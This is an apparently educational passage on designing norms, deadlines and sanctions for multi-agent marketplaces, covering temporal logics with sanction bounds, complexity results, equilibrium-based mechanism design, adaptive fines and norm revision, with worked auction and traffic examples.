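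The score would also be weaker in a marketplace where agents can change their names. After one false report an agent has a score of 0.33, but a newcomer has 0.67, so a liar would do better to leave and register again. The operator could give newcomers a lower score, but then their honest reports would count for less.

Mistakes are especially harmful when the sanction is permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that temporary suspensions would harm compliant agents less but also deter violators less. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) separates sanctions from the institutional functions that make them proportional and reversible. A right of appeal is one way to make sanctions reversible, but it would also need a deadline, because a winner that could appeal at any time could keep its fine from ever becoming final.

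## Choosing deadlines and sanctions for the whole system

The marketplace operator wants every sale to be completed. One norm about payment cannot ensure this, so the operator needs several norms that work together. The survey in Villata's special issue names two tasks for the designer: norm verification, which is checking whether a given set of norms ensures a system-wide property, and norm synthesis, which is finding a set that does.

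### Adding up deadlines

Suppose a sale has three steps, each with its own norm, and a courier delivers the goods on the day the seller hands them over.

| When this happens | this agent | must do this | within |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wins the auction | the winner | pay the price | 3 days |
| The price arrives | the seller | ship the goods | 2 days |
| The goods arrive | the winner | confirm receipt | 1 day |

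If everyone complies, every sale ends within 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 days. No single norm sets this limit, which is stricter than the operator's original aim that a sale should end eventually. The limit depends on all three deadlines. If the shipping norm had no deadline, a seller could keep the goods for years without violating it, even if the payment deadline were shortened to an hour.

The operator could instead count every deadline from the close of the auction and require payment by day 3, shipping by day 5 and confirmation by day 6. Complying agents would still finish within six days. But if the winner paid on day 6, the seller would already have missed its deadline through no fault of its own. Relative deadlines avoid this, but they let one agent's delay push back every later step.

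### When one agent prefers the fine

Suppose a winner gains more from delay than the fine costs, so it pays on day 10. The seller then has until day 12 to ship and the winner until day 13 to confirm. The sale ends a week late, although the seller did nothing wrong. If the winner never pays, the shipping norm never comes into force and the sale never ends. The delay can also spread to other sales, for instance if the seller was counting on the money to pay for a lot it had won itself.

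Long chains of steps often finish late even when agents meet most deadlines. If agents complete each step on time in 95 percent of cases, independently of the other steps, about 86 percent of three-step sales end within six days. With ten steps, only about 60 percent would end on time.

The operator can guarantee a weaker property by deciding what the platform does at each deadline. For example, the platform could hold the winner's money until the winner confirms receipt. If the winner has not paid by day 3, the platform cancels the sale. If the seller has not shipped two days after payment, the platform returns the money, and if the winner has not responded a day after delivery, the platform pays the seller. Every sale is then completed or cancelled within six days, whatever the agents do. This arrangement needs all three deadlines but no fines, though fines still help keep cancellations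 rare.

### Two checks on a set of norms

A designer can add up the days by hand for three norms in a row, but not for thirty that interact. Alechina and colleagues give a general method for checking a system after a normative update, where the update adds the sanctions and removes the runs that violate regimented norms. They assume that at least one run remains, because otherwise norms so strict that they removed every run would count as preventing late payment.

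To state properties of the updated system, they extend a standard temporal logic with bounds on sanctions. E≤Z means "there is a run from here on which the agent incurs at most the sanctions in Z", where Z says how many times each sanction may occur. A designer has two main things to check:

- **E≤0 F good:** the agent can reach a good state without incurring any sanction.
- **¬E≤Z F bad:** the agent cannot reach a bad state for Z or less.

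In the five-state model of the auction, with a single fine for missing the payment deadline, the checks give these results:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E≤0 F complete | The sale can end without a fine | true |
| ¬E≤0 F overdue | The payment cannot become overdue without a fine | true |
| ¬E≤{fined} G unpaid | The winner cannot withhold the price for ever for one fine | false |

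The last check fails because the fine falls due only once. If the operator charges it again each day, the check succeeds for any finite number of fines.

A sanction-free route has to exist from every state where a duty begins, not only from the start. Suppose a bank transfer takes one day during the week and three over a weekend. If payment is due within two days, an agent that wins on Friday cannot avoid the fine, even though one that wins on Tuesday can. The operator should therefore check that E≤0 F complete holds in every state where an agent has just won. The bound still applies after the sale is complete, so the check also fails if the only way to complete the sale makes a later fine unavoidable.

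Both checks assume that a sanction follows every violation at once. In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009) treat this as something to verify with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs for one that breaks a stated property. In what they call an autocratic society, the system inspects the norms after every action. In the most liberal one, the monitor is a separate process, and the designer has to assume that it runs regularly. Their definition of enforcement requires only that a sanction follow eventually, so a platform would satisfy it however long it took to collect a fine. A marketplace needs a stricter definition that gives the platform a deadline for collecting the fine.

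### Groups of agents

A completed sale depends on at least two agents, so Alechina and colleagues also define a logic for groups. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤Z φ means that the agents in group C have a joint strategy that ensures φ whatever the other agents do, while the members of C incur sanctions of at most Z. Each norm now specifies which agent it binds.

The winner alone can ensure that the payment arrives without a fine, so ⟨⟨winner⟩⟩≤0 F paid is true. But ⟨⟨winner⟩⟩≤0 F complete is false, because the seller might not ship. The winner and the seller together can ensure that the sale is completed without a fine.

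The notation can also express whether an agent depends on others to avoid sanctions. If ⊤ is a statement that is always true, ⟨⟨winner⟩⟩≤0 G ⊤ means that the winner can avoid every sanction, whatever the seller does. The formula is true if the duty to confirm receipt begins when the goods arrive, but false if the winner must confirm by day 6, because the seller can hold the goods until day 7.

Groups can also get around norms that stop individuals. The ban on sellers bidding for their own goods stops a seller from driving up the price alone, but a seller can still do it without a fine by using an accomplice whom the ban doesn't cover. Checking the pair together would reveal this. However, the framework has no norms addressed to groups, so the designer has to divide a group's duty and sanction among its members.

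### What the complexity result means in practice

Alechina and colleagues prove that checking a property of a single-agent system with norms is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input, though the time may grow exponentially. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Alechina and colleagues also show that the check for groups of agents is in PSPACE.

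Without sanctions, a standard algorithm can examine each state separately, but with norms, an agent may reach the same state with different duties open, depending on what happened earlier. If each of n duties is either open or closed, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. The proof of hardness uses this dependence on the past to turn a logical puzzle into a system in which an agent first chooses "true" or "false" for each variable, and prohibitions then penalise it for using the opposite value later. Finding a run without sanctions amounts to solving the puzzle.

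It matters to an operator what makes the running time grow. One method takes time exponential in the length of the formula. Another, which the paper mentions but does not spell out, takes time exponential in the sanction bound but only polynomial in the number of states and transitions. Neither is a serious concern if the operator checks short formulas involving a few fines.

The number of states is a bigger worry. Forty auctions with five states each have 5⁴⁰ combined states, or about 9 × 10²⁷, while checking each auction separately means checking only 200 states in total. Separate checks are sound as long as the auctions do not affect each other. They do affect each other if a bidder with 100 euros wins two lots at 100 euros each, because the bidder can pay for only one.

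### What agents will choose

The checks establish what agents can do and what fines they would incur. A winner that can complete a sale without a fine may still prefer to take the fine. To predict its choice, the designer needs to know what the agents want. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) apply it to norms and sanctions.

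Bulling and Dastani had already presented the basic framework in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, where they split each norm into two rules. One might classify parking without paying as a violation, and the other might attach a fine of 50 euros to it. The rules have no separate place for a deadline, so a designer has to include it among the facts about a state, such as "three days over and not paid".

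Each agent has a ranked list of statements about runs, and each statement has a numerical value. A run's value to that agent is the value of the first statement on the list that is true of the run. The designer specifies which runs are acceptable for each combination of preferences the agents might have. The norms succeed if every Nash equilibrium leads to an acceptable run. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

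The word "every" makes this a demanding test. Suppose a winner and a seller each lose 15 euros if the other is late. Being late saves an agent 6 euros if its partner is punctual, but 12 if the partner is late too. The table gives one agent's result in each case:

| Fine | Both punctual | Only this agent late | Only the partner late | Both late | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | −15 | −3 | both late |
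| 10 | 0 | −4 | −15 | −13 | both punctual, or both late |
| 13 | 0 | −7 | −15 | −16 | both punctual |

A fine of 10 euros is enough to keep an agent punctual if it expects its partner to be punctual. But if two agents each expect the other to be late, both will be late and pay the fine. Only a fine above 12 euros removes this equilibrium. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) separates the aim of creating an equilibrium with the behaviour the designer wants from the aim of ruling out equilibria without it.

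A set of norms that leaves no equilibrium also passes the test, because every equilibrium is then trivially acceptable, so a designer should check separately that one exists. Another problem is that sanctions in this framework can change any fact about a state. In the paper's worked example, the sanction changes the unwanted state so that the actions leading to it no longer work, which is effectively regimentation. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that such norms can steer agents in almost any way, and suggest limiting the facts that norms may change.

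Checking a given set of norms is hard because it involves two nested searches. For every combination of strategies that leads to an unacceptable run, there must be an agent that would gain by switching. Deciding whether any suitable set of norms exists adds a third search, over the possible sets. The two problems are complete for the second and third levels, respectively, of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP. The 2016 article describes this complexity as high but in line with that of related problems.

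The larger obstacle in an open marketplace is that the operator has to list the agents' possible preferences. If it assumes that nobody gains more than 12 euros by being late, the result doesn't cover a winner that gains 50.

### Letting a program find the norms

In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming nothing about what agents want. The designer supplies the possible actions, the existing norms and an objective about what groups of agents can and cannot bring about. The algorithm then searches for a norm that secures the objective. For example, a designer might require that a group of young offenders be unable to hold a road race while ambulances remain able to drive fast. A general speed limit would prevent the race but also slow the ambulances, whereas a limit that applied only to the offenders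 would meet both requirements.

Each norm is a small state machine that keeps track of past events. One example forbids an agent from taking a certain action after some event has occurred twice. In the marketplace, such a norm could count an agent's late payments and block its bids after the second. A prohibition that starts with one event and ends with another, like the seller's ban during an auction, needs only two internal states. All these norms are regimented, although the researchers say their approach is easy to adapt to sanctions.

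In typical cases, the worst-case time for synthesis grows at least as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 16 for n = 2 and more than four billion for n = 5. Deciding which existing norms to remove in order to meet a new objective is also doubly exponential.

A norm that meets the objective may still cost too much to enforce or obey. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) assigns a cost to each prohibited action. A designer can then limit the highest cost at any step or the average cost over a whole run. A short pandemic lockdown, for example, has a high cost while it lasts but may have a low average cost. The paper shows that limiting the highest cost is no harder than synthesising a norm without regard to cost, but minimising the average cost is not always possible.

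Their example of a crossing helps to explain why. An ambulance travels north and south, a car travels east and west, and they crash if both go at once. Stopping the ambulance for a step has a cost of 100, and stopping the car has a cost of 1. A traffic light that stops each in turn has an average cost of 50.5 per step. But the ambulance can choose to wait, so it only needs some steps when the car has to stop. Stopping only the car has an average cost of 0.5 if done every second step, 0.1 if every tenth, and 0.01 if every hundredth. There is always a norm with a lower cost, but a norm that never stops the car fails because the ambulance can then never be sure of crossing safely.

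The problem arises because the objective has no deadline and requires only that the ambulance can always cross eventually. If the ambulance had to be able to cross at least once in every ten steps, stopping the car once in every ten would minimise the average cost. Alechina, Logan and Perelli show that, for a restricted class of objectives without deadlines, a program can still find norms whose average cost is as close to the minimum as the designer likes.

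### Fines that adjust themselves

An operator that does not know what its agents want can also start with a guess and correct it. *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2009) describes a simulated system that set its own fines. Each duty in a contract had a fine that started at zero. After every step, the system raised the fine by 0.1 if too many of the agents facing the duty had violated it, and otherwise lowered the fine by 0.01. The threshold was roughly 10 percent of those agents if everyone in the simulation faced the duty at that step, and rose to about 25 percent if only a few did.

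The 10,000 simulated agents differed in two respects, each measured by a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random. An agent with risk tolerance R signed a contract only if the highest fine was at most 10R/(1 − R). An agent with social awareness S kept a duty if the gain from breaking it was at most 10S/(1 − S). For a single duty that costs 10 to fulfil, these formulas imply the following:

| Fine | Agents that refuse to sign | Signers that break the duty | Possible contracts signed and kept |
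|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| 8 | 44% | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In this simple case, the fine makes contracts more reliable but does not increase the number that agents keep. It drives away as many agents as it persuades to comply. This supports the researchers' decision to have the system look for the lowest fine that keeps violations tolerable.

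Over 1,000 steps, the fines rose and then settled, fluctuating slightly because the system kept trying lower ones. When agents considered the whole contract before acting, fines on the later duties alone were sometimes enough, because an agent that could trust its partner to perform later had a reason to perform now.

The simulation is old, and its assumptions favor the idea. The system detected every violation at no cost, agents could not escape a fine, and the population never changed. The system adjusted only fines. It had no deadlines to set, because agents kept or broke each duty when their turn came.

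### Revising deadlines and other parts of a norm

Sometimes no size of fine is right because the norm itself is wrong. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a ten-kilometre road on which no car should spend more than 35 minutes. The speed limit is 15 kilometres per hour and the fine is 10,000 euros. A car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes, so compliance defeats the system's purpose. The operator could raise the limit to 20, which allows a 30-minute trip, or apply it only in heavy traffic or on the first half of the road. It could also cut the fine to 5 euros and let drivers break the limit.

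They call a revision a relaxation if fewer runs violate the new norms than the old ones, and a strengthening if more do. Any other replacement, such as switching priority on a narrow road to cars from the opposite direction, is an alteration, and its effects are harder to predict. To choose among them, the operator needs records of whether agents obeyed the norms and whether the system met its objective. If the system misses its objective when agents obey a norm, the operator should relax or alter the norm. If it misses the objective when they violate the norm, the operator should strengthen the norm or raise the fine.

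Whether an earlier deadline relaxes or tightens a norm depends on the kind of norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues state that making a deadline condition true in more states relaxes a norm, because the norm then ends sooner. This is correct for a prohibition and for a duty to keep something as it is, but for a duty to pay, an earlier deadline produces more violations. Moving the marketplace's payment deadline from day 3 to day 5 therefore relaxes the norm. An operator that shortens a deadline should apply the change only to auctions that close afterwards, because otherwise agents that were on time under the old deadline will be late under the new one.

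The 2018 paper contains no experiments. In *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz automated the revision of sanctions and tested it in a traffic simulator. Their method learns from past runs how obeying each norm relates to achieving the objectives, and combines this with an estimate of the agents' preferences to decide which sanctions to change. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule depends only on how often agents violate a duty, so it would keep raising the fine on the slow road.

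### GeoSense, a game with deadlines and fines

Designers have also put these ideas into working software. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, describes a 2013 version of GeoSense, a game that people normally play outdoors with smartphones. A truck carries radioactive waste across a map and tries to stay hidden. Pursuers take radiation readings, which are higher nearer the truck, and a coordinator places a virtual coin on the map to show them where to take the next one.

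The rules became norms with deadlines and sanctions measured in points. When the coordinator places a coin for a pursuer, the pursuer must take a reading there within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. The coordinator must not place another coin in the same spot. A truck that enters a forbidden area loses 500 points. One program tracks the norms and imposes the penalties, while the agents run separately in N-2APL, a language for norm-aware agents. The program and the agents communicate through a shared store of facts, where the agents look up their new duties.

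The truck agent in the example wants to reach a certain position within two minutes and drop some of its waste within one minute. It ranks reaching the position above avoiding losing 500 points, and ranks avoiding that loss above dropping waste. It will therefore cross a forbidden area to reach its destination, but not to drop waste.

GeoSense shows that agents can weigh deadlines and sanctions while a system runs. Dybalova and colleagues report no comparison with other rules or with no rules, so it does not show whether the norms improved the game. Only software agents played in this version. The framework could not express a duty for "some pursuer" to take a reading, with a penalty for the whole team if nobody did.

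### Trade-offs

A shorter deadline reduces the maximum time for the whole sale but penalizes more agents that did their best. Suppose that of a hundred honest winners, 80 can pay within one day, 95 within three and 99 within five. If the other two deadlines stay at three days in total, complying agents finish every sale within four, six or eight days, but 20, 5 or 1 of these winners incur a fine they could not avoid. The maximum time depends only on the sum of the deadlines, so the operator can take a day from a step that agents find easy and give it to one where delays are common.

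Heavy fines prevent both harmful and useful violations. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira cite an argument from the economics of law that a fine should equal the harm done if the authorities catch every violation and agents are neutral towards risk. If a late payment costs the seller 4 euros and earns the winner 6, a fine of 4 euros paid to the seller leaves the seller no worse off and the winner 2 euros better off. A fine of 10 euros prevents the delay, so that gain is lost. But an operator that has promised to complete every sale within six days cannot allow profitable delays, so it has to set the fine above the largest gain it expects. It should then be more certain that the norm is right. On the slow road, the 10,000-euro fine does more damage than a 5-euro fine because drivers obey the norm to avoid it.

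More expressive norms take more work to check, according to the survey in Villata's special issue, and agents also have to reason about them. GeoSense therefore accepts only restricted norms. Each obligation's deadline is a length of time counted from when the obligation starts, each sanction is a single fact, and prohibitions never expire. The ban on sellers bidding for their own goods would fit only if the operator made it permanent, which would do honest sellers little harm.
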